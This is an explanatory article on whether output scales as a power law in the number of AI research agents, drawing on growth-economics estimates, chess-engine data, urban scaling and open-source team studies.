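# How output scales with the number of AI agents, and whether the exponent holds at very large numbers

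## What does the scaling exponent measure?

The scaling exponent, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is a number that describes how output rises with the number of workers who produce it. Economists use it in a simple rule:

Y = aN^λ

In the equation Y = aN^λ, Y is output, N is the number of workers active at the same time, a is a constant that depends on the task and the units, and λ is the scaling exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many workers.

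Growth economists have applied rules of this form to research since the 1990s, and forecasters of AI progress now apply them to AI agents. An agent is one running copy of an AI model that works on a task with its own context and tools. The forecasters use estimates of λ from data on human labour over limited ranges of N, but apply them to thousands or millions of agents.

Taking logarithms turns the rule into log Y = log a + λ log N, so a power law is a straight line with slope λ on a chart with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. Each doubling of N multiplies output by 2^λ, whether the team grows from two agents to four or from half a million to a million.

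Real data may not lie on a straight line on a log-log plot. Economists call the slope at a given point on such a plot the elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. When the input is the number of agents, N, the elasticity is the local exponent. It equals λ at every N under a power law and varies with N for any other curve. Asking whether the exponent holds at very large numbers therefore means asking whether the local exponent is the same at a million agents as at a hundred.

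Suppose a lab goes from 100 agents to 1,000,000, a 10,000-fold increase. If the power law holds over that whole range, output rises by a factor of 10,000^λ.

| λ | Output after one doubling of agents | Increase in agents needed to double output | Output gain from 100 to 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07× | 1,024× | 2.5× |
| 0.4 | 1.32× | 5.7× | 40× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 4× | 100× |
| 0.7 | 1.62× | 2.7× | 631× |
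| 1 | 2× | 2× | 10,000× |

An error of 0.1 in λ changes the predicted gain from a single doubling by about 7 per cent, which ordinary noise in the data would easily hide. Over the 10,000-fold jump, the same error changes the prediction by a factor of 2.5. These figures assume that the line stays straight, and the larger problem is that it may not.

The exponent may not stay constant as the number of agents grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a power law for research, then an alternative in which progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The reason is that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later researchers with work that is harder to split. The local exponent of a plain logarithm is 1/ln N, which is about 0.22 at a hundred agents and 0.07 at a million. Extrapolating a constant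 exponent of 0.22 from a hundred agents to a million would predict a 7.4-fold gain, while the logarithmic curve gives a threefold gain. Near a hundred agents, the two curves are hard to tell apart.

Returns can also diminish faster than they do on a logarithmic curve. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) orders the possibilities from more-than-proportional returns, through power laws and logarithms, to curves that level off at a ceiling, where the local exponent is zero.

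### Copying a factory, adding workers, adding researchers

The intuition that twice the workers should give twice the output owes much to an argument about factories. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the standard version. A firm that wants to double its production of computer chips can build a second, identical factory with the same materials and identical workers. Output doubles, and nobody has to design the chip again because both factories use the existing design. Economists call this the replication argument. It concerns returns to scale, meaning how output responds when all physical inputs and labour grow together. Doubling them all at least doubles output, since the firm can always do the same thing twice and may find something better to do.

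If a factory doubles its workers but not its machines, more people have to share the same machines. In the textbook production function Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling L alone multiplies output by only 2^(1−α), or about 1.59 if α is one third. The labour exponent can therefore be below 1 even in a perfectly run factory, because there are fewer machines per worker.

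The replication argument fails for researchers because a second team that repeats the first team's work guarantees no extra progress, even with its own laboratory and computers. Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Any number of factories can use a chip design once it exists, so the design is extremely valuable, but discovering it a second time adds almost nothing. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that more research inputs speed up progress only to the extent that a lab can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

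So the floor of 1 that applies to the chip maker does not apply to research. Forecasters do not treat 1 as an upper limit either. Naam reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in an illustrative model, assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ = 1. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling effective research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, an exponent of nearly 1.4.

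Research output also lacks a natural unit. Chips can be counted, but a lab can express the same advance as computing power saved, points on a benchmark or problems solved, and the exponent depends on which measure it uses. If one index of progress is the square root of another, its λ is half as large. A benchmark score may rise by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effort, and such a curve has no constant exponent. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that the size of the elasticities they attach to their index of AI capability depends on how they scale the index. Two studies may therefore report different exponents only because they measured output differently.

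### The idea production function

The equation that most forecasts start from goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the leading growth models of the early 1990s the economy's long-run growth rate depended on the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have brought ever faster growth. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that Cunningham and colleagues use, its core is

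dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

In the equation dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β), A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which new technology arrives, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how that rate responds to the number of researchers when the existing stock of knowledge is held fixed. The difficulty exponent β measures how fast further progress gets harder as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero, growth keeps slowing when the number of researchers stays constant.

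In his 2004 chapter, Jones writes φ for 1−β and explains that it is the net effect of two opposing forces that work over time. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which economists call standing on shoulders. But researchers also tend to find the most obvious ideas first, which makes new ones harder to find, just as fish become harder to catch as a pond's stock runs down.

λ reflects an effect among people working at the same time, which Jones and Williams (1999) call the "stepping on toes effect" in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*. More research effort brings more duplication, so the average researcher achieves less. The duplication may be accidental, as when two people independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as in a patent race, where firms run parallel programmes because only the winner gets the patent. In Jones and Williams's model,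 λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 represents this effect.

The two exponents are easy to confuse in data, because over a long period they act together. Hold L constant, start from a technology level A₀, and the equation has an exact solution after a time T:

A(T)^β = A₀^β + βL^λT

Over a short period, the gain in technology is close to L^λ A₀^(1−β) T, so it is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. Over a very long period, the starting level A₀ stops mattering, and A(T) becomes proportional to L^(λ/β). A researcher who compares large and small teams over decades will therefore estimate the ratio λ/β, and can't determine λ from that ratio alone.

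When technology and research effort both grow steadily, the same ratio, λ/β, equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI software, on the rough assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. (Their measure of effort combines people with computing power, so their exponent applies to the two together.) A ratio of 1 fits both λ = 1 with β = 1 and λ = 0.4 with β = 0.4. The difference hardly matters when growth is slow and steady, but after a sudden 10,000-fold jump in the number of researchers, progress would at first run 10,000 times as fast in the first case and about 40 times as fast in the second.

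### What counts as N

This is why N has to be the number of workers at one moment, with their output measured over a fixed period. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents a well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and recording how progress over a fixed period depends on the number of agents. This would separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from those that arise because the problem gets harder as the work advances.

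The exponent depends on the length of time over which output is measured. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify the improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. The local exponent for any large team is therefore practically zero over ten minutes, though it might be reasonably high over a year.

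A total of agent-hours doesn't show how many agents worked at once, and output depends on that number unless λ = 1. In 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that makes 880,000 agent-hours, the same as a hundred agents running for a year. With λ = 1, and leaving aside the growing difficulty of the problem, both groups would achieve the same amount. With λ = 0.5, the hundred agents would achieve ten times as much, though they would finish a year later.

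Extra copies also differ from faster agents and from more capable ones. Ten agents can look into ten questions at once. One agent that runs ten times as fast can cover the same questions in the same time, and it can also finish a chain of ten steps, each dependent on the last, in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary copies cannot speed up such a chain. Trammell applies the point to AI experiments, where more computing power lets a lab run more of them at once, but shortening each one takes a technical advance such as faster chips. A more capable agent may find an idea that no number of weaker copies would reach.

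Forecasting models often combine the number of agents and their capability into one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues count effective researchers as N = K·C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs the agents, C is their capability and γ converts capability into an equivalent number of copies. This is convenient for forecasting, but anyone trying to measure λ has to separate the two. If a lab runs ten times as many agents as last year, on a better model, and gets five times the results, the calculated exponent is 0.7. But some of the gain came from the better model, so the true λ for copies is lower.

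A count of agents also needs a stated speed, because a given set of chips can generally serve many slow agents or fewer fast ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that finds the largest number of coding agents a system can run at once with each agent meeting a set minimum speed.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the number of agents the world's chips could run rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The estimate is based on calculations of how many agent requests each type of chip can serve at once. A Russian trade-press report on the analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. It adds that one of the newest chips reached only about half its calculated capacity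 in a check with a real model, and that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. If agents used all the added capacity and were no better or faster than before, a year's growth would multiply output by 4.6 with λ = 1, by 2.9 with λ = 0.7 and by 1.8 with λ = 0.4.

Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. They define an agent as one continuously running session, and warn that they compare agents with human workers only on hours, not speed or quality.

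Inside a single lab, the number of agents doing research can grow much faster than the world's computing capacity, because the lab can move computing power over from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Spending can also rise without more agents, if a lab gives each agent a costlier model or a longer task. Still, at that pace a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over a year.

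## What exponent do data on human researchers give?

Data on human research usually provide an estimate of the ratio λ/β and seldom of λ itself. The most precise separate estimate of λ described below, about 0.4, comes from counts of the tests that developers ran on a chess program. The estimate for the whole American economy is 1.33, with an error so wide that λ could be zero. The largest rise in research effort in any of these datasets is about thirtyfold, over 66 years.

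### Why steady growth yields only a ratio

The rule that steady growth reveals λ/β follows from the growth rate in the idea production function, g = L^λ A^(−β), with L for research effort and A for technology. Taking logarithms gives

log g = λ log L − β log A

In steady growth g does not change, so each year the two terms on the right must rise by the same amount. If effort grows at the rate g_L and technology at the rate g_A, then λg_L = βg_A, or

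λ/β = g_A / g_L

Every pair of exponents in that proportion fits the whole record equally well. A longer record doesn't help, because each extra year gives the same information as the earlier ones. To estimate λ, an economist needs years in which effort departs from its trend, for example because of a funding cut or a crash programme, before the stock of technology has changed much.

Real series fluctuate, so they hold a little information for separating the two exponents. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of statistical methods, gives a rule of thumb for how much. If ρ is the correlation between log effort and log technology, n observations are worth only about n(1 − ρ²) for this purpose. In the best-known American data ρ is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are worth about three.

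### The American economy and its industries

Most forecasters take these data from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* examined industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers, fell sharply. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

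Dividing progress by the number of researchers assumes that λ is 1, which attributes the whole 18-fold fall in output per chip researcher to the problem getting harder. The same data are equally consistent with a λ of 0.4, in which case crowding among researchers would account for a 5.7-fold fall (18^0.6) and growing difficulty for only a 3.2-fold one.

Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, measures technology for the economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so over those 66 years TFP rose about 2.5-fold and effort almost 30-fold. Dividing the TFP growth rate by the effort growth rate gives a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues report β of about 3.1, assuming λ = 1, which makes the ratio 0.32.

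Erdil and colleagues estimated both exponents at once from the same series, using a version of the equation that allows for random fluctuations. Their best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The range within one standard error of the estimate for λ is 0.5 to 2.15. A thousandfold rise in effort would at first speed up progress about 34-fold at the lower value and nearly three million-fold at the upper one.

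They also tested whether the data show any effect of research effort on productivity. To gauge the error, they refitted the model to 100 artificial versions of the series, and six of these gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress down. A formal test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule out zero. They conclude that anyone who believes a growing research workforce drove American productivity must do so for reasons outside this data set. The ratio is estimated more precisely. If λ is positive, the ratio is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

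Part of the trouble is how research effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues divide total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But graduates in 1949 differed from graduates in 2015, and the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. On the second point, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average ability fell as research drew in a larger share of the population. Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β at about 3/5 after removing this effect. If the same correction applied to the whole American series, the rise in effort at constant quality would be closer to sevenfold than thirtyfold.

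Like research effort, productivity is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and one close to zero. The estimates differ largely because they use different figures for China's output in 1978. Combined with the same data on research effort, the first would give a substantial return to research and the second almost none.

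The ratio also varies widely between industries. Trammell and Korinek note that the semiconductor research workforce grew only one fifth as quickly as chip performance, which implies a ratio of about 5 under the strong assumption that the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light as another case, but dropped it because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not construct a matching count of researchers.

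The ratio depends on the measure of progress, so a ratio of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy doesn't mean that chip researchers get in one another's way less. With the square root of chip density as the measure, the ratio for chips would halve, but λ, which in this equation describes the response of the growth rate, would stay the same.

### A chess program

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that volunteers have improved since the early 2010s, and its records are unusually good. Erdil and colleagues used the records from 2013 to 2024. They measured progress by converting gains in playing strength into the computing power that the better software saves, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared system on which contributors try out proposed changes. That number grew by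 about 23 per cent a year, or roughly tenfold over the period.

Effort and progress were much less closely correlated in the Stockfish data than in the American data, so the fit could estimate the two exponents separately. It gave λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07), and a test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of about 0.004. If λ is 0.39, ten times as many tests made Stockfish improve about 2.5 times as fast. The range within two standard errors of λ is 0.23 to 0.55, so even if the power law held, a thousandfold increase in tests would speed up improvement by anywhere from 5 to 45 times.

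The input is the number of tests, though, not the number of people who came up with ideas to test. Tests use donated computing power, and an exponent on tests may be higher or lower than one on programmers. Faster progress may also lead volunteers to run more tests, and Erdil and colleagues say this could bias their result in either direction. They call the evidence weaker than they would like and think a different specification could overturn it.

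The simple method can also be far off, as it is for Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, and dividing that by 23 per cent gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted ratio of 0.83. The division is exact only when growth is steady. Stockfish's growth was not steady, because the project is young and its efficiency jumped in 2020, in the middle of the record, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

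### Software and AI research

Most software has no daily record of progress, only an estimate of how many times more efficient its algorithms became over a number of years. Erdil and colleagues used one such estimate for each of four fields, and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Because one estimate cannot determine two exponents, they started with a broad prior over plausible values and updated it with the data.

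| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | λ (range) | β (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) |

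The central values for λ all lie above 1, but this is very weak evidence that researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work. The ranges run from far below 1 to far above it, and the starting assumption had a median of 1 for both exponents.

Studies of AI research mostly estimate only the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. For language models, it uses estimates that the computing power needed for training halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and that the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. It settles on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every 6 months, and concludes that software has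 probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put λ/β above 1.

The estimate is sensitive to how fast efficiency improves. The 8-month doubling time has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort triples each year, a 14-month doubling time gives a ratio of 0.54 and a 5-month one gives 1.5. Doubling times for other kinds of AI vary even more, from 25 days for a system that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition.

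The ratio of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use is just as sensitive to the choice of figures. The estimates they list for yearly growth in efficiency run from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, as they assume, those two figures give ratios of 0.4 and 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, or four- to ninefold from 2022 to 2024, but they include people who do no research. The two sets of data also cover different periods, since the efficiency estimate goes back to 2012 and the staffing figures only to 2022.

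Forethought's efficiency figures don't capture new abilities, which it thinks may be the larger part of progress, so its ratio may be too low. Labs also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments over the same years. This biases estimates that count only people upward, because they include progress that the extra experiments made possible. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this bias by using a combined measure of effort, but raising the number of agents alone would have a smaller effect than their ratio implies.

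The main data sets compare as follows.

| Record | Rise in research effort | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (Bloom and colleagues; Erdil and colleagues) | almost 30-fold | 66 years | λ/β of 0.25 to 0.32; λ of 1.33, indistinguishable from 0 |
| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues; Trammell and Korinek) | 18-fold | over four decades | λ/β of about 5 |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | about 10-fold, in tests | 11 years | λ of 0.39, β of 0.48 |
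| Leading AI labs (Cunningham and colleagues) | 4- to 9-fold, in staff | 2 years | λ/β of about 1 |

### What a shock to research effort would add

A sudden change in research funding or staff would avoid the problem of steady growth, because effort would change while technology stayed the same. The change must come from outside the field. If governments give more money to subjects that already look promising, progress and effort rise together and the estimate of λ is too high, while if they give more to subjects that have stalled, it is too low. Economists therefore look for an instrument, an event that changes research effort and affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish and found none that they trusted.

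Even an exogenous increase in research spending need not raise N in proportion. When a field already employs a large share of the available specialists, part of any new money goes into higher salaries, so doubling the budget buys less than twice the research. Patents, a common measure of research output, depend on patent law as well as discovery. A regression of patents on budgets could therefore give a low exponent that reflects wages and patent law more than duplicated work.

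Some pooled evidence suggests that λ is below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines many earlier estimates) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which fits the duplication effect that Jones and Williams describe. But the underlying studies measure input and output in different ways, and pooling them does not remove any bias they share.

### From thirtyfold over decades to a thousandfold at once

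American research effort grew 5.15 per cent a year, doubling about every 13 years. At that pace, a thousandfold rise would take 134 years. During this growth, universities founded departments, fields split into specialties, firms built laboratories and each generation of students learned what the last had found. Any exponent estimated from this record includes the benefit of having decades to reorganise and find useful work for new researchers. A lab that multiplies its agents a thousandfold in a year won't have that time.

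After a jump in research effort, different values of λ can lead to different levels of technology for generations, even if λ/β is the same. Suppose technology grows by 1.41 per cent a year, λ/β is one third (the rounded American figure), and research effort rises a thousandfold overnight, then resumes its old growth rate. If λ = 1 and β = 3, technology after ten years is about 7 times the level it would otherwise have reached. If λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, it is only 14 per cent higher. Both cases eventually lead to a tenfold gain, but the second would need more than two centuries to get halfway there.

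The historical data also fit a curve that is not a power law. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the growth rate of technology rises with the number of researchers but never passes a ceiling, perhaps because some experiments must follow others. Growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant for more than a century while the number of researchers has risen greatly. Economists who follow Jones think this is because ideas are getting harder to find. Alternatively, growth may already be near the ceiling, in which case the local exponent is close to zero and adding any number of researchers would raise growth very little. Trammell and Korinek say the two explanations are difficult to separate empirically.

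Better statistics on the same series will not settle this, because neither the American data nor the chip data contain a jump in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect their own formula to hold if AI pushes research off its steady path, and they list measuring the return to research under those conditions as future work. Until then, forecasters have to choose λ largely by judgement.

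## Do human scaling exponents hold across orders of magnitude?

Three human records cover a far wider range than the thirtyfold rise in American research effort: cities with tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, the world's population since prehistory, and software projects with between two and about 1,700 developers. None of them gives a single exponent that holds across the whole range and under different methods. City output rises in proportion to population or somewhat faster. Software output may grow faster than the team while the team is small, but beyond about 50 developers it grows at most in proportion to team size, and the broadest study implies an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.65.

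### Cities

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and three co-authors compared cities of different sizes and reported that patents, wages and economic output rise faster than population. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) lists the exponents as 1.27 ± 0.02 for American patents, 1.12 ± 0.02 for American wages, and 1.13 to 1.26 (± 0.1) for output in the European Union, Germany and China. By these exponents, an American city with twice the population of another has 2.4 times the patents, or 21 per cent more per head, and 9 per cent higher wages per head.

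Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, attribute the pattern to the way cities concentrate social networks in one place. But N in these fits is the number of residents, most of whom never file a patent. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) cites a finding that large American cities have more patents because a larger share of their residents are inventors, and that inventors there are no more productive than elsewhere. If so, patents rise roughly in proportion to the number of inventors, with an exponent of about 1, and the extra 0.27 in the exponent for residents reflects the concentration of inventors in large cities.

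The exponents also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) built cities from the 8,850 wards, or small census areas, of England and Wales. They joined neighbouring wards wherever population density passed a threshold, then added outlying wards that sent enough commuters to the city. Varying both thresholds gave them more than 20,000 maps. Total income rose in proportion to population on every map, and so did most of the other quantities they examined.

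Arcaute and colleagues' conclusion about patents depended on the minimum city size. The exponent was greater than 1 when they included every city above 10,000 people, but they could not rule out an exponent of exactly 1 when they included only cities above 50,000. Under a true power law, leaving out the smallest cities would not change the slope, apart from noise. But the patent data were very noisy, with some cities of more than 180,000 people registering no patents in a decade and Cambridge registering far more than its size would predict.

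Exponents also depend on city boundaries in other countries. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) compares the two official definitions of a French city and finds that switching between them can move the exponent for the same quantity from one side of 1 to the other. A 2024 review, *Urban Scaling Laws*, still lists the choice of boundary as a recurrent objection.

A second problem is that the usual fitting method counts a village as much as a city of ten million. It takes logarithms and finds the straight line closest to the points, with each city as one point. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, note that half of Brazil's people live in the 201 largest of its 5,565 municipalities, so the fitted line mostly describes the small municipalities where the other half live. They fitted five models to 15 datasets, including one that gives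 every person equal weight and so follows the large cities.

| Quantity | Exponent, each city counts equally | Exponent, each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, United States | 1.11 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.02 |
| Economic output, Brazil | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 1.17 ± 0.04 |
| Patents, United Kingdom | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.25 |
| Patents, OECD countries | 1.29 ± 0.27 | 1.08 ± 0.17 |
| Cinema visits, European Union | 1.46 ± 0.19 | 1.06 ± 0.09 |
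| Deaths from AIDS, Brazil | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.05 |

The exponent for American output hardly changes, which makes it the best case for a stable exponent. Deaths in Brazil rise much more slowly than population among small towns, but roughly in proportion to it among large cities. A single exponent fitted to the Brazilian data therefore describes either the small towns or the large cities, depending on the model.

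In 12 of the 15 datasets, Leitão and colleagues could reject all five models, so the error bars on those exponents are not real confidence intervals. Based on the least bad fit, they classed four quantities as proportional to population, four as rising faster and three as rising more slowly, and left four undecided. Both sets of patents came out as proportional. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) reaches a different conclusion about patents in OECD cities. An exponent of 1.43 predicted correctly for only about 37 per cent of the cities, and a simple power law probably does not describe them.

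Newer work has not settled this question. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) again finds that output rises faster than population across Brazil's largest cities, but it uses the same straight-line fit to logarithms.

### World population

The longest record covers all of humanity. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two premises. Because ideas are nonrival, a larger population should produce faster technical progress. And for most of history, as Thomas Malthus argued, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so population grew only as fast as technology allowed. Together these imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Kremer found that the data support this over most of history.

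The proportionality is an exponent of 1, but it is not λ. Suppose technology grows at the rate N^λ A^(−β), as in the idea production function, and suppose that everyone in the population counts as a potential inventor. If food is the limit, A has to rise with N^s, where s is land's share of output, just to keep income per head from falling. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

N^(λ − βs)

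Kremer's result requires λ − βs = 1. If λ/β is 0.32, as in the postwar American economy, and land's share s was one third, then βs is slightly larger than λ. The exponent λ − βs is then slightly negative, so a larger population would never have grown faster. Under these assumptions, the American ratio cannot describe the ancient record. Either ideas became harder to find at a different rate before the industrial age, or something other than the number of people sped up invention.

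Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, attributes much of the growth in new ideas to property rights, which improved the rewards for inventors. In his simulated economy, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, earlier discoveries for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245. Since population grew roughly a thousandfold, a factor of 108 corresponds to an exponent on population of about two thirds.

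The population figures, which Jones takes from Kremer, fit the rule only loosely. The world had about 50 million people in 1000 BC and 100 million in 500 BC, a growth rate of 0.14 per cent a year. Between AD 200 and 400 the population was nearly four times as large as in 1000 BC, but it stayed at 190 million. The rule also fails at the largest populations. Since the 1960s the world's population has more than doubled, while its growth rate has fallen because richer families have fewer children.

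Kremer's second test compares societies that had no technological contact with one another, so it does not depend on the shape of one curve. Societies that started with more people went on to have faster technical change and faster population growth. This is good evidence that population size matters, but there are too few such societies to determine an exponent.

### Teams on one task

People in a city or on a continent mostly work on separate things. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured people working on a single task, pulling on a rope, and published his results in 1913. Each person pulled less hard as the group grew. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) reports that he found individual output fell roughly linearly with group size.

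A straight-line decline in output per person rules out a constant exponent. Suppose each added person reduces everyone's pull by 7 per cent of what one person can pull alone. Two people then pull 1.86 times as much as one, four pull 3.16 times as much, and eight pull 4.08 times as much. A ninth person would lower the total. The local exponent is about 0.85 at two people, 0.65 at four and close to zero at eight. A power law fitted to the groups of two and four would predict 5.4 for the group of eight, which is almost a third too high.

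Researchers usually give two reasons for the Ringelmann effect: people make less effort when others share the work, and they lose effort in coordinating.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change, so researchers can study the same question across a wide range of team sizes. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the active developers and commits (batches of submitted changes) in each. On average, output rose with the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

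One of their explanations is that people contribute unevenly. A few developers make most of the commits, and the largest contributor alone accounts for a sizeable fraction of the total. The more people take part, the more likely it is that one of them is extraordinarily productive, so the total rises faster than the number of people. Commits may also trigger further commits, as when one developer adds a feature and another fixes a bug in it.

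Even in this study, the exponent falls with project size. Sornette and colleagues found faster-than-proportional growth mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to a critic, put the limit at 30 to 50 people working at the same time, with an exponent of about 1 or less beyond that.

The critics, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer, examined 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each. They measured output as the number of characters changed in seven days, and defined the team as everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days. Maillart and Sornette report that output per team member fell with team size to the power −0.86, or −0.75 when output was measured in commits. Total output therefore rose with an exponent of only 0.14 or 0.25. At 0.14, ten times as many developers change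 only 1.4 times as much text.

Both groups agree that small teams differ from large ones, but most of the gap between their exponents, 4/3 and 0.14, comes from how they counted people. Suppose 100 people have contributed to a project in the past 295 days, ten of them in the past five days. The 2014 study would set N at 10 and the critics would set it at 100. If 100 casual contributors then each fix one small error and leave, the critics' N doubles while weekly output barely changes, so their exponent comes out close to zero. In the 2014 study's count, the newcomers raise N only in the weeks when they produce something, which pushes the exponent up.

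The five-day count includes only developers who made at least one commit, so the total can never be smaller than N, as Scholtes and colleagues pointed out. Maillart and Sornette replied with a counterexample. If the most active developer makes 10 commits and the j-th most active makes 10/√j, then five developers make 32 commits and 25 make 86, which is an exponent of about 0.6. The reply is correct over that range. But in the same example the hundredth developer makes exactly one commit, and everyone after that must also make at least one to be counted. The total then grows by at least one commit per person, and the exponent climbs towards 1 however little the newcomers do. This measure therefore cannot show an exponent that stays below 1 over several orders of magnitude.

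Counting characters instead of commits matters less, since the critics' exponent was far below 1 with either measure. Gote and colleagues compared eight measures of output, from lines changed to the complexity of the code, and found them highly correlated when averaged over a team.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested the competing explanations by running each group's method on both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output rose faster than team size.

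| Method | Random sample (2014 study) | Large projects (critics) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day count, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Five-day count, all slopes kept | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 295-day count, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 295-day count, first 330 days dropped | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The result depends much more on the method than on the choice of projects. Even the critics' large projects showed faster-than-proportional growth under the five-day count, and most of the randomly chosen ones showed slower-than-proportional growth under the 295-day count.

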